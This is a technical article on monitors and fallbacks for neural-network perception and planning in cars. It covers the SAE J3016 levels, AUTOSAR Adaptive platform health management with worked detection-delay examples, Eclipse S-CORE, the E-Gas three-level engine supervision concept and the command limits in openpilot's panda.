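# Runtime supervision and safe fallback for learned components in automotive software

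## Learned components, monitors and fallbacks in a vehicle

Runtime supervision means checking software while it operates and acting when the check fails. Carmakers used it long before they used machine learning, for instance to catch an engine controller that delivers more torque than the driver asked for. Cars now also contain learned components, which are software parts, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Supervision consists of a monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks the learned component while the vehicle is running and raises an alarm if the check fails. The fallback is what the vehicle does after the alarm: it restarts the component, carries on with reduced function, hands over to a driver, switches to another controller, or stops.

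### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a car. The camera produces a frame, a grid of pixel values, some tens of times a second. A perception network turns the frame into a list of objects, each with a box, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Further software links the box to boxes in earlier frames, estimates distance and speed, and predicts where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at every point along it, and a controller converts the trajectory into actuator commands for steering angle and braking. If the perception network leaves the pedestrian off the list, the car will not brake, even if every later stage works correctly.

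Learned components entered this chain at perception because little else works there. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) argues that only deep neural networks can find pedestrians in colour images in surroundings as uncontrolled as a street. In driver assistance, such as lane keeping or adaptive cruise control, learned components are still typically used for perception, often with hand-written planning and control behind them and a human watching the road. Driverless cars tend to use learning later in the chain as well, for prediction and increasingly for planning. Some designs, including those of a few driver-assistance products, train a single network to go from sensor data to a trajectory.

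This chain can fail in very different ways. The process that runs the perception network may crash, and a simple timer then detects within a few cycles that the object list has stopped arriving. A hardware fault may flip a bit in memory or disable a row of the image sensor. Engineers know these faults well enough to list them in advance, and they build checksums, self-tests and duplicate circuits to catch them. But the network may also run on time on working hardware and still output an empty road where a pedestrian is standing. The timer, checksum and self-test all miss this error because nothing has broken.

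The network's own confidence score is a poor guide in that situation, because the softmax function that usually produces it was not designed to measure the chance of being right. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a network can be wrong with high confidence, and that softmax only rescales the outputs so that they add up to one.

### What a monitor can check

Monitors in cars look at one or more of five things.

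- Execution timing: the monitor checks that each process starts, finishes and follows the others on schedule, a job that software platforms such as AUTOSAR Adaptive build in.
- Actuator commands: it checks that the requested steering, braking or acceleration stays within fixed limits on its size and rate of change.
- The model's inputs or internal signals: it checks whether the image, or the pattern of activity inside the network, resembles what the training data produced.
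- Planned motion: it checks that the chosen trajectory keeps the car on the road and leaves it room to stop.
- Agreement with a second system: it checks whether another sensor, network or driving computer arrives at a compatible answer.

Timing checks and command limits are simple and need no knowledge of the scene, so they cannot detect that the pedestrian is missing from the object list. A command not to brake, for example, is within any limit. A check on planned motion does better only if it gets its obstacle data from another source, because a trajectory straight through the pedestrian would pass a check that uses the same faulty list. Ferreira and colleagues criticize traditional safety monitors in general for often relying on the perceived state of the world without checking it.

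The evidence is mixed for the remaining two options, the model's own signals and the second system. Checks on the input image can detect water droplets, bad lighting and sensor defects, according to Ferreira and colleagues, but simple versions miss subtler changes. One of the survey's examples is a pedestrian detector that was trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. Checks on the network's internal activity use richer information, but their results vary with the dataset and the layer chosen, and researchers have not settled on guidelines. A second sensor is powerful for checking geometry. For example, laser range measurements can show that there is a solid object where the network has labeled open road, but they are much less useful for identifying the object. The survey also reports a comparison in which several detection methods did poorly despite good results in the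 papers that introduced them, so a monitor's published score deserves some suspicion until someone else has reproduced it.

Part of the trouble is that many of these monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong, and they would prefer to judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions. But a vehicle in traffic has no correct answers to check its predictions against. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies from many industries and note that correct answers are often unavailable at runtime, so monitors rely on proxies such as data drift, a shift in the inputs away from the training data. A manufacturer may be able to tell from a month of drift that a model is ageing,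 but drift is of very little use in judging whether the current frame contains a pedestrian.

Every monitor will sometimes stay silent when the component is dangerously wrong (a missed failure) and sometimes intervene when it is not (a false alarm). Tightening the alarm threshold reduces missed failures but causes more false alarms, and the increase can be large. Researchers often report how many bad inputs a monitor catches when its threshold accepts 95% of the good ones. At that threshold, a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce about 1.5 false alarms every second if the monitor judged each frame alone, which is too many for a car to brake each time. A designer can require the alarm to persist over, say, five frames before the car reacts, which removes many false alarms but delays the reaction by a sixth of a second.

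Crude sensing can also make an emergency brake too cautious. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that relies on a laser alone. Because it cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, it would have to stop the car for every object it senses, which is safe in a narrow sense but makes the car close to useless.

### Why switching off may not be safe

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by entering a state that is safe without the failed function, usually "off". Conventional cruise control, for example, releases the throttle and the driver carries on driving. A fail-operational system keeps the function running after a failure, perhaps in reduced form, for long enough to reach safety, which requires redundant components. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) includes two examples that fit this description: a car that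 loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a safe stop, and a car that loses a computing module and switches to a redundant one.

Switching off a failed function does not make a moving car safe. At a motorway speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car whose steering function shuts down in a bend will leave its lane within a second or two unless someone is holding the wheel. Emergency braking keeps the car in its lane but may put it in the path of the traffic behind. Ferreira and colleagues note that the default reactions in research on visual perception are to hand control back to a human or brake hard. They report that a handover can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast response, and that hard braking may be unsafe on a highway. Switching to a simpler controller would be better, but it is hard to design one that works without learned perception, and a backup that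 cannot detect the road can do little except stop the car.

### Who provides the fallback

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 by what the human and the system are each expected to do. Three of these levels matter most for supervision.

At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver is the fallback, who watches the road, supervises the system and takes over whenever necessary. At level 3 the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for). The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must respond to a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. A car at 30 m/s travels 150 m in five seconds. At level 4 the system must provide the fallback itself, and the people on board may all be passengers.

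The fallback often ends in what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state to which a person or the system brings the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. At levels 2 and 3 the human is responsible for reaching this state, and at level 4 the system must do it. A level 3 car may reach it without the human in some circumstances, for example when there is a clear shoulder beside it, but cannot be relied on to do so everywhere. If the human never responds, a separate vehicle function may stop the car in its path.

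Under J3016, a fallback is needed after either a system failure (a malfunction that prevents reliable driving) or an exit from the operational design domain. A network that has not malfunctioned but overlooks a pedestrian on an ordinary road in good weather fits neither case very well. At level 2, the driver is supposed to notice the error. At level 3, nobody has to be watching the road, and the system will not issue a request to intervene unless a monitor has raised an alarm, so the outcome starts to depend on the quality of the monitor.

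J3016 accepts a stop in the current travel path as a possible minimal risk condition. A proposal published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that this makes the standard depend on the system's weaknesses. It distinguishes the condition that a given system can attain from the condition one should expect given the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be the best that any system could do, so the two conditions are the same. If the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best that this system can do. But the automated system has still failed, even if it made the right choice with what it had left, because the road and the wheels would have allowed the car to reach the shoulder.

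The argument has some force, because if any stop counts, then every system that can stop at all meets the requirement for level 4, and level 3 disappears. The proposal's acknowledged drawback is that somebody has to draw a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is not obvious which side a brake actuator falls on.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are not yet in force. A United Nations notice dated 30 July 2026 gives countries party to the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Possible end states in draft guidance for the rules, as summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, include stopping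 in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the same guidance, would have systems that leave their design domain aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not they rely on a human fallback.

### The time budget

A fallback that arrives late is worth nothing. Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, work with the fault-tolerant time interval: the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The supervision has to fit inside it:

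detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a lane 3.6 m wide, has 0.9 m to spare on each side. If a steering fault accelerates it sideways at 2 m/s², it reaches the lane line after about 0.95 s. If a monitor detects the fault in 0.2 s and the steering responds 0.2 s later, the car has moved only 16 cm and there is ample room to correct it. A driver who needs several seconds to take over would be too late. An alarm at 0.9 s would also be too late, even though the car has not yet reached the line, because it has 9 cm left and is moving sideways at 1.8 m/s. Reaction time therefore has to include the time the car needs to respond.

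*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which nothing bad has happened yet. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the controller can keep anything bad from ever happening. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash. A monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback while everything still looks fine, before the car leaves the safe set.

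The arithmetic is the same for a learned component, but it is harder to say when to start counting. If a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s is approaching a person standing beside a broken-down car on a motorway 80 m ahead, braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, takes about 56 m. That leaves 24 m, or 0.8 s, before braking must begin. The vehicle travels 15 m during a 500 ms delay and 5 m while waiting for five frames to confirm an alarm. If the network had missed the same person at 200 m and detected them ten frames later, the error would not have mattered. Ferreira and colleagues cite work that found an obstacle detector's errors were a threat only at certain speeds and distances. The time available depends on the scene, and the car's information about the scene comes from the component that may be wrong.

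### Failures without a list

Supervision can work without knowing why the main controller fails. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to introduce a monitor and a backup controller whose design does not depend on how the main controller works. The system relied on the positions of the aircraft and the ground, which it could get without input from the pilot, so it needed no list of the ways pilots can fail.

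A car often lacks independent knowledge against which to check a learned model's output. A conventional monitor tests for known faults, such as a missed deadline, a corrupted message or a torque above its limit. There may be no such list of faults for a learned model, because nobody has written a specification of a pedestrian in terms of pixels from which to derive one. The monitor must then either detect errors that nobody described in advance or catch their consequences later in the processing chain, using information that did not come from the model.

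## AUTOSAR Adaptive: separating applications from supervision and recovery

Carmakers usually get timing checks from a software platform, the layer between the operating system and the applications, instead of writing them anew for each program. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers, suppliers and software companies, publishes specifications for two such platforms, which vendors implement in their products. The Classic Platform is for small microcontrollers, such as the one that runs an engine, and the Adaptive Platform is for larger computers with an operating system such as Linux or QNX. Perception and planning software normally needs one of these larger computers. The current release of the specifications, R25-11, dates from November 2025.

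AUTOSAR Adaptive separates four jobs: applications report their progress, a health manager checks the reports, a state manager selects a recovery action, and an execution manager starts and stops the programs. The people who train a pedestrian detector therefore do not have to decide what the car does when the detector hangs, and whoever does decide can consider the other programs running on the same computer.

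### Who does what

Suppose a perception network runs on such a computer as a process, a running program with its own memory. Its developers mark points in the code, which AUTOSAR calls checkpoints, such as "frame received" and "object list published". The process reports each time it passes one. Under AUTOSAR's *Specification of Platform Health Management* (2025), a part of the platform called Platform Health Management compares these reports with limits an engineer has configured. If the reports break the limits, it notifies State Management, which chooses a recovery, and Execution Management carries it out.

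State Management mostly works with function groups. AUTOSAR's *Specification of State Management* (2023) defines a function group as a set of processes that need consistent control. The group's state determines which of them run. A perception group might have a "full" state in which the camera network, the object tracker and the radar software all run, a "reduced" state with radar only, and an "off" state. In 2022, AUTOSAR introduced a state machine design for controlling function groups. A table assigns the machine's next state to each error value, and entering a state triggers a list of actions, such as switching a function group from "full" to "reduced".

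The states depend on the project. AUTOSAR standardizes the path from an alarm to a decision, but the carmaker has to work out whether the car can drive safely on radar alone, for how long, and when it should stop.

Execution Management also checks that each process starts within a time limit and, when asked to stop, stops within another. Platform Health Management begins to count periodic reports only once the process has reported that it is running. If the perception process crashes, for example after an illegal memory access, Platform Health Management normally stops its checks on that process and sets their results to "correct". Execution Management, which can send its own error notifications, therefore has to report the crash to State Management. Platform Health Management's checks mainly catch a process that is still running but is stuck, slow or executing its steps in the wrong order.

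This software is backed by a hardware watchdog, a timer that resets the computer unless it receives a signal in time. Within the platform, only Platform Health Management communicates with the watchdog, so the watchdog in effect supervises Platform Health Management. If Platform Health Management crashes, its signals stop and the computer restarts. AUTOSAR supports simple watchdogs, which need a signal before a deadline, window watchdogs, which also reject a signal that comes too early, and question-and-answer watchdogs, which require the correct reply to a changing question. The stricter types help detect when Platform Health Management is stuck in a faulty loop that still sends signals.

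### Alive, deadline and logical supervision

Platform Health Management can check a process in three ways, for which AUTOSAR's *Specification of Health Monitoring* (2024) gives the rules.

- Alive supervision counts how often a process reaches a checkpoint in a fixed period and compares the count with a minimum and a maximum. It suits work that repeats, such as publishing an object list for every frame.
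- Deadline supervision measures the time from one checkpoint to another, for example from "frame received" to "object list published". It detects an arrival that is too early or too late, and also one that never comes.
- Logical supervision checks that checkpoints occur in an order that the programmer allowed. A process that went from "frame received" straight to "object list published" without passing "network finished" would fail.

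How much these checks can detect depends on where the developers put the checkpoints. AUTOSAR explains that with a single checkpoint, the monitor can only establish that the application, or one part of it, is running cyclically at the right rate. If the reporting call sits in a loop that keeps running while the network hangs in another thread, the count will still be normal. Checkpoints at every block and branch would detect more errors in the program's flow, but they make the configuration large and complicated.

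The 2025 AUTOSAR specification allows only the process that owns a checkpoint to report it. If another process does, Platform Health Management must ignore the report and raise a security event, so a healthy process cannot report checkpoints for a stuck one. The reporting process must also supply the timestamps, so delays in sending the report to Platform Health Management do not affect the measurement. This measures the process's own timing more accurately, but it does not include any delay in delivering the object list to the planner.

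### From a missed report to a reset

Platform Health Management keeps a status for each check. Engineers can combine checks from one function group into a "global supervision", whose status is the worst among its active checks.

| Status | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OK | Reports are within the limits | Nothing |
| FAILED | Alive supervision has found bad cycles, but no more than the tolerance allows | Platform Health Management keeps checking and does not notify State Management |
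| EXPIRED | Alive supervision has exceeded its tolerance, or a deadline or sequence check has failed once | Platform Health Management notifies State Management |
| STOPPED | A check on the operating system, State Management or Execution Management has stayed EXPIRED for a configured time, which may be zero | Platform Health Management triggers the watchdog |

A fifth status, DEACTIVATED, means no check is active, for example because the process has ended. FAILED originates only in alive supervision. Deadline and logical supervision have no tolerance, so a single late frame takes them directly from OK to EXPIRED.

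The notification to State Management contains the function group, an error code and the kind of supervision that failed. ISO 26262 requires a reaction to a safety-relevant failure, so Platform Health Management also starts a timer. If State Management does not respond before the timer runs out, Platform Health Management stops signalling the watchdog and triggers a reset. It does the same if State Management replies that it cannot handle the failure, or if State Management is not accepting notifications. In 2021, AUTOSAR removed the option to retry a failed notification.

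The timeout is hard to set because AUTOSAR describes the reply in two ways. It describes the timeout as a wait for an acknowledgement, which State Management could send within milliseconds. But it also defines an error-free return from the same function call to mean that the recovery succeeded, and a recovery that restarts a large process can take seconds. If an engineer allows 50 ms for the acknowledgement and the vendor's product replies only after the restart, the watchdog will reset the computer in the middle of a normal recovery.

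After State Management replies without an error, Platform Health Management takes no further action on that notification. It resumes supervising the perception process if that process restarts. It is not responsible for checking whether the car has slowed down or the driver has taken the wheel.

A watchdog reset affects every function on the computer, including those that were working. AUTOSAR calls it a last resort for ensuring freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one element cannot make a more safety-critical element violate its requirements. If a restart takes ten seconds, for example, a car at 30 m/s travels 300 m during that time, and something other than this computer has to steer and brake. The reset may also happen before the software can save the reason for it. AUTOSAR suggests keeping the reason in memory that survives a reset and reading it at the next start, which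 could be important to crash investigators.

### When the recovery software fails

The usual recovery route depends on both State Management and Execution Management working. If State Management hangs, notifying it has no effect. If Execution Management hangs, State Management can still decide to restart the perception process but cannot carry out the restart. AUTOSAR therefore reports a failure of either one directly to the watchdog.

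The status first becomes EXPIRED and can stay EXPIRED for a configured time while the software writes the cause of the error to permanent memory, if it does so. The status then becomes STOPPED, and Platform Health Management triggers the reset. If the configured time is zero, the status becomes STOPPED at once. A perception process can leave EXPIRED through an ordinary restart, but a check on State Management or Execution Management stays EXPIRED until the watchdog acts.

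The arrangement handles most failures of the supervisors by adding a simpler supervisor underneath, but the code that services the watchdog can also be wrong. AUTOSAR warns that a programming or memory error in that code could stop the watchdog from resetting the computer when it should, and suggests adding checkpoints or another internal check there too.

### A perception process that misses reports

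AUTOSAR sets no default limits, so the outcome depends heavily on the values an engineer chooses. Suppose the perception process reports "object list published" every 50 ms, and alive supervision counts the reports over a 1 s cycle. The engineer expects 20 reports per cycle, accepts up to 2 more or fewer, and tolerates 2 failed cycles.

A cycle passes if its final count is from 18 to 22. Under AUTOSAR's 2024 specification, each failed cycle adds one to a counter and each passing cycle subtracts one, down to zero. The status is FAILED while the counter is at 1 or 2. At 3, the counter exceeds the tolerance and the status becomes EXPIRED.

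Now the process hangs. It still exists, so Execution Management has no crash to report, but it publishes nothing. If it had already made 18 reports in the current cycle, that cycle still passes, and three more cycles have to fail before Platform Health Management notifies anyone. Counting from the first missing report, this gives

longest detection delay = (tolerated failed cycles + 1) × cycle length + accepted shortfall × reporting interval

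= 3 × 1 s + 2 × 0.05 s = 3.1 s

The shortest delay is one cycle less, 2.1 s, which happens when the current cycle ends just one report short of passing.

In the earlier motorway example, a car at 30 m/s had 0.8 s before it needed to brake for a person 80 m ahead. Without braking, it would reach the person after about 2.7 s, and with these settings that could happen before State Management received a notification. Tolerating no failed cycles would shorten the longest delay to 1.1 s, which is still longer than the 0.8 s available.

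A shorter cycle helps more. With a cycle of 200 ms, 4 expected reports, an accepted shortfall of 1 and no tolerated failures, the longest delay is 0.25 s, or 7.5 m of travel. That leaves about 0.55 s for the notification, the decision and the response of the brakes. This is probably not enough time to restart a process and load a large network into memory, so the fallback has to be something already running, such as radar-based emergency braking. The tighter settings also cause more false alarms. Two missing reports in a single cycle, perhaps because another program briefly took up the processor, would trigger a recovery.

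A hang is also the easiest failure for alive supervision to detect, because every later cycle fails. If an overloaded computer drops one frame in ten, 18 reports arrive each second, and under the original settings the status stays OK indefinitely. If good and bad cycles alternate, the counter moves between 0 and 1 and the status never becomes EXPIRED. If every two bad cycles are followed by a good one, the counter runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and the status becomes EXPIRED after the fifth cycle.

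Alive supervision checks only the count in each cycle, so it can also miss a serious gap. If the process freezes for 400 ms and then publishes eight late object lists in a burst within the same cycle, the total is still 20, but the car has driven 12 m without fresh information.

If the object list has to follow the frame within 70 ms, deadline supervision will raise an alarm soon after that time has passed if the process freezes between the two checkpoints. But it has no tolerance for a single late frame, and if the process gets stuck before it reports "frame received", deadline supervision has no start time to measure from. An engineer would probably want alive supervision as well. It also makes sense for the planner to check the age of every object list it receives, so it can stop using old data without waiting for the platform to arrange recovery.

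### A punctual process that misses a pedestrian

None of these settings helps in the earlier case, where the network runs on time but misses a pedestrian. If the process publishes 20 object lists a second, each within 70 ms of its frame, and reaches every checkpoint in the right order, then alive, deadline and logical supervision detect no fault, and the status stays OK even if the pedestrian is missing from all 20 lists.

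Better limits would not help Platform Health Management detect the mistake, because it never receives the information it would need. In the 2025 specification, the function for reporting a checkpoint returns nothing and takes only the checkpoint's identifier, so an application cannot use it to pass an object list, an image or a confidence score.

More checkpoints would not help much either. In an ordinary program, a wrong result often comes from a wrong branch, which logical supervision might detect. A typical perception network performs the same sequence of arithmetic whether the street is empty or full of people, so it would pass the checkpoints in the same order even if there were one after every layer.

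These checks work without a list of the reasons why software fails. A deadlock, a processor slowed by heat and a neighbouring program that uses too many resources all produce late reports, so one limit covers all three. The checks do need a definition of correct timing. The programmers can supply one because they decided how often the process should run, but they have no comparable definition of a correct object list.

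### How recovery moved to State Management

AUTOSAR used to separate monitoring from recovery less clearly. The 2019 release allowed recovery through an application. In November 2020, release R20-11 made Platform Health Management a monitor that notifies State Management. AUTOSAR's *Specification of State Management* (2020) records the corresponding move of error reactions for supervised software into State Management.

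Leaving recovery to State Management makes sense because it coordinates software updates and changes of driving mode. A monitor that restarted a process on its own could interfere with one already under way. The disadvantage is that this adds a step between alarm and action, and the acknowledgement timer and the watchdog exist partly in case that step fails.

Later releases specify recovery in more detail. The newest adds error codes for state machines and a timeout for their lists of actions (AUTOSAR, *Specification of State Management*, 2025).

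### What Health Channels could report

Platform Health Management could once receive more than timing information, through Health Channels. AUTOSAR defined a Health Channel as carrying information about the health of a system or part of one, such as a supply voltage, the result of a memory test, the state of the operating system kernel or a subsystem's own status report. The monitor then checked whether the reported value was within its limits.

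That definition seems wide enough to have covered a monitor for a learned component. A program that judged the camera image too dark, or the input too unlike the training data, could have reported "degraded" through a Health Channel. The channel would have provided a standard way to pass on the program's judgement, but would not itself have detected a pedestrian the component had missed.

AUTOSAR marked Health Channels as obsolete in R21-11 and removed them from the Platform Health Management specification in R24-11. Its change history gives no reason. The general health monitoring specification of 2024 still mentions Health Channel supervision in its overview, though its detailed rules cover only alive, deadline and logical supervision. The 2025 document still has a Health Channels field in one of its configuration tables.

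An application that detects a possible problem with its own output now needs another way to prompt a change of state. AUTOSAR's 2023 State Management specification provides for a project-specific control application that evaluates information from the system and requests such a change. A carmaker could write one that requests the "reduced" state when a perception monitor raises an alarm. The timer for notifications from Platform Health Management does not cover this request, so the carmaker must ensure by other means that State Management acts on it. Platform Health Management can still check that the control application keeps running.

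A cruder option is for the perception process to withhold its checkpoint reports when it detects that its results may be unreliable. The status would expire and State Management would receive its notification. But the notification would indicate a timing failure, so State Management might well restart a process that was working correctly, even though fog had caused the problem.

AUTOSAR has a newer concept, the System Health Monitor, which can combine health information from several computers in a car into health indicators. The 2024 specification defines reliability as how much to trust a system given its uncertainties, which seems close to what a learned component needs. However, AUTOSAR does not standardize how to calculate the indicators, so developers still have to do the hard part of turning a dark image or an odd pattern of network activity into a number.

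AUTOSAR also removed its requirements for deterministic execution in R24-11, according to its *Specification of Execution Management* (2025). A deterministic process gives the same outputs for the same inputs, which makes it much easier to run two copies of a program and treat any difference between them as a fault. A carmaker can still build such a comparison, but the platform specification no longer sets out the support for it. The comparison would not detect the network's failure to recognize the pedestrian, because two identical copies would make the same error.

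### Limitations

AUTOSAR lists several limitations of Platform Health Management in the 2025 release, and a few of them matter for automated driving.

The supervision limits on a process cannot change while it runs. Suppose a car enters its "reduced" state and the perception process drops from 20 frames a second to 10 to save power. Unless the process restarts, Platform Health Management still requires 20 reports and, under the settings above, declares the process EXPIRED after three cycles, so the recovery causes a new alarm. The engineer can avoid this by restarting the process with new limits, which leaves the car without that process for a while, or by choosing limits wide enough for both rates, which weakens the check. A draft function lets a process switch its supervision off and on again, but AUTOSAR warns that disabling supervision is critical and that the safety case has to account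 for the time without monitoring.

The response time that matters for the pedestrian runs from the camera through perception and planning to the brakes, and these stages are usually separate processes. The general health monitoring rules allow a check to use a chain of checkpoints across different parts of the software, but the 2025 specification does not define how the status of such a check changes between OK and EXPIRED, so a vendor has to define this.

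One failure can also prevent notification of another. AUTOSAR acknowledges that a global supervision may remain STOPPED without further notifications when more failures follow, and that this could hinder recovery. A similar problem seems to arise with EXPIRED, because Platform Health Management sends its notification when the status switches to EXPIRED. If the camera network and the tracker share a global supervision and the tracker fails while the network is still EXPIRED, the global status does not switch again, so Platform Health Management sends no second notification. Giving each process its own global supervision avoids this but requires more configuration.

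Platform Health Management currently cannot forward its status or checkpoint reports to another health manager. In a car with two driving computers, each computer therefore supervises its own software. The carmaker needs another mechanism, such as the System Health Monitor, for one computer to take over when the other fails. AUTOSAR also leaves the use of several hardware watchdogs to the vendor.

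Supervision can itself cause false alarms. If a healthy application loses its connection to Platform Health Management, its checkpoint reports stop arriving, and State Management receives a request to recover it. AUTOSAR accepts this and considers it unnecessary to define anything further. An unnecessary restart hardly matters for a music player, but it is a hazard for the only camera network in a moving car.

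### Eclipse S-CORE

Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project to build a shared software core for vehicle computers, divides the work differently. Its *Health Monitor* document describes a library that works with a Launch Manager and monitors applications similarly to AUTOSAR's Platform Health Management, with the same alive, deadline and logical supervision. The Launch Manager supervises the Health Monitor using only alive supervision.

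Eclipse S-CORE's draft *FMEA (Failure Modes and Effects Analysis)* describes what happens if the Health Monitor's background thread gets no processor time. The thread then misses an alive notification to the launch daemon, which detects the gap and starts a safety reaction. In AUTOSAR Adaptive, Platform Health Management would send the corresponding alarm to State Management, which would decide on a recovery and pass it to Execution Management. Combining detection and reaction in one daemon leaves fewer messages to lose and fewer timeouts to set, but a fault in that daemon could disable both functions, so more depends on whatever monitors it.

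The same analysis leaves two obligations to other people. The engineer who integrates the software must give the monitoring thread enough processor time, because a starved monitor looks just like a failed application. All code that shares a process with the monitor must also be developed to ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four integrity levels (A to D) that ISO 26262 uses to set how strict development must be. For a perception application, this could include the software that runs the neural network. Neither obligation concerns the content of the network's output. Judging by its three checks, S-CORE's Health Monitor would also rate as healthy the process that ran on time but missed the pedestrian.

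## E-Gas and openpilot: limiting commands to the actuators

Timing checks cannot detect a wrong command that arrives on time. Carmakers faced this problem in engine control when they replaced the cable between accelerator pedal and throttle with a pedal sensor, a computer and an electric motor. A software error could open the throttle while the driver's foot was off the pedal. A working group of German manufacturers, including BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, therefore agreed on a common three-level concept for supervising the engine computer, called E-Gas after the German term for an electronic accelerator.

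### Three levels in an engine controller

Level 1 is the function itself. It reads the pedal, works out how much torque the driver wants, and sets the throttle, fuel injection and ignition to produce it. It also contains ordinary diagnostics, such as a comparison between the pedal's two position sensors. The program is large, and engineers keep changing it to suit new engines and emissions rules.

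Level 2 checks the result with its own, simpler code. From the pedal position, the engine speed and any other legitimate requests, it calculates the highest torque the engine should be producing. It then estimates the actual torque from measurements such as air flow and ignition timing, and tests whether

actual torque ≤ permissible torque + tolerance

Suppose the driver's foot is off the accelerator, and Level 2 permits 20 Nm with a tolerance of 30 Nm. If the engine produces 150 Nm for longer than a set time, Level 2 cuts the power to the throttle motor. A spring then moves the throttle to a slightly open position, which leaves enough engine power to drive slowly to the side of the road.

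The first two levels usually run on the same processor, so a damaged processor could get both the torque and the check wrong. Level 3 uses a separate chip to test the processor, like the question-and-answer watchdogs that AUTOSAR supports. To answer each question, the processor runs a test calculation that exercises the instructions Level 2 depends on. After several wrong or late answers, the chip switches off the throttle motor independently of the processor. The processor also tests the chip by occasionally giving a wrong answer on purpose and checking that the chip's error count goes up.

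With this arrangement, manufacturers can apply their strictest development methods to the small second level instead of the whole engine program. ISO 26262 formalizes this idea as ASIL decomposition.

Level 2 works well because it can check the torque against the pedal position, which directly measures what the driver wants. When adaptive cruise control is on, though, the permissible torque has to include the cruise control's request. If a learned component fails to detect a stopped lorry and the cruise control requests torque to accelerate, the engine delivers it and Level 2 detects no fault.

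### From openpilot's driving model to the car

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. Owners run it on a small computer that they fit to their car, where it takes over from the factory lane keeping and cruise control. On its *Safety* page, comma.ai describes openpilot as a level 2 system that requires the driver to pay attention at all times.

A neural network does most of the driving. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, a third-party study of the code, the planner is a small transformer, a type of network suited to sequences. It takes image features from the last two seconds (ten frames) and outputs a desired acceleration and a desired curvature. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn, so a bend with a radius of 500 m has a curvature of 0.002 per metre. Other software turns the two numbers into messages for the particular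 model of car. A monitor for this design can examine the commands, but unlike the monitor in the pedestrian example, it may have no object list to check between the camera and the commands.

The messages have to pass through panda, a microcontroller that connects openpilot's computer to the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units. Panda runs ordinary C code, with separate rules for each make of car. According to comma.ai's documentation for *opendbc*, the project that now contains these rules, panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing to the car until software selects a safety mode. One mode allows all output, but comma.ai disables it in the released firmware, so anyone who wants it has to build their own version.

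Within a safety mode, the variable "controls_allowed" determines whether panda will pass on commands to steer or accelerate. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated comma.ai post from an earlier generation of the hardware, the variable becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake must always make it false immediately. In the version the post describes, pressing the accelerator did so too, unless the user had chosen to allow acceleration while openpilot was engaged.

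Panda reads the pedal and cruise signals from the car's own network, so it can block steering commands after the driver brakes even if openpilot hangs or keeps sending them. This supports the first of the two requirements on comma.ai's current *Safety* page, which is that the driver must always be able to retake control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button. The second is that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

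### Which commands panda accepts

For the second requirement, comma.ai follows ISO 11270 for lane-keeping assistance and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. The company calculates that, under its steering limits, a car at maximum actuation takes 0.9 s to move 1 m sideways.

The code has to express this in whatever units a given car's steering accepts. For Ford models, which take a curvature command, an earlier version of the rules shows what such limits look like:

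- The commanded curvature cannot exceed 0.02 per metre, a turn with a radius of 50 m.
- At 25 m/s and above, it can rise by at most 0.0001 per metre from one message to the next. At 5 m/s the permitted step is twice as large.
- Above 10 m/s, it has to stay within 0.002 per metre of the curvature the car is actually driving, or move back towards it.
- The requested acceleration cannot exceed 2 m/s², and braking cannot exceed 3.5 m/s².

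The first of these limits gives little protection on a motorway. Lateral acceleration is the square of the speed times the curvature, so at 30 m/s the maximum curvature would mean 18 m/s², about twice what tyres can manage on a dry road. The next two limits provide the protection at that speed. A curvature error of 0.002 per metre corresponds to 1.8 m/s² at 30 m/s. But the permitted band moves as the car turns in response to the command, so these limits mainly slow the change in curvature.

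Panda's checks also depend on accurate measurements. It calculates the car's actual curvature from its speed and yaw rate (how fast the car rotates). It also checks the messages that carry these signals for corruption and gaps. For Ford cars, it compares speeds from two sources and withdraws permission to control the car if they differ by more than 2 m/s. A speed reading that is 2 m/s too low at 30 m/s would understate lateral acceleration by about 13%.

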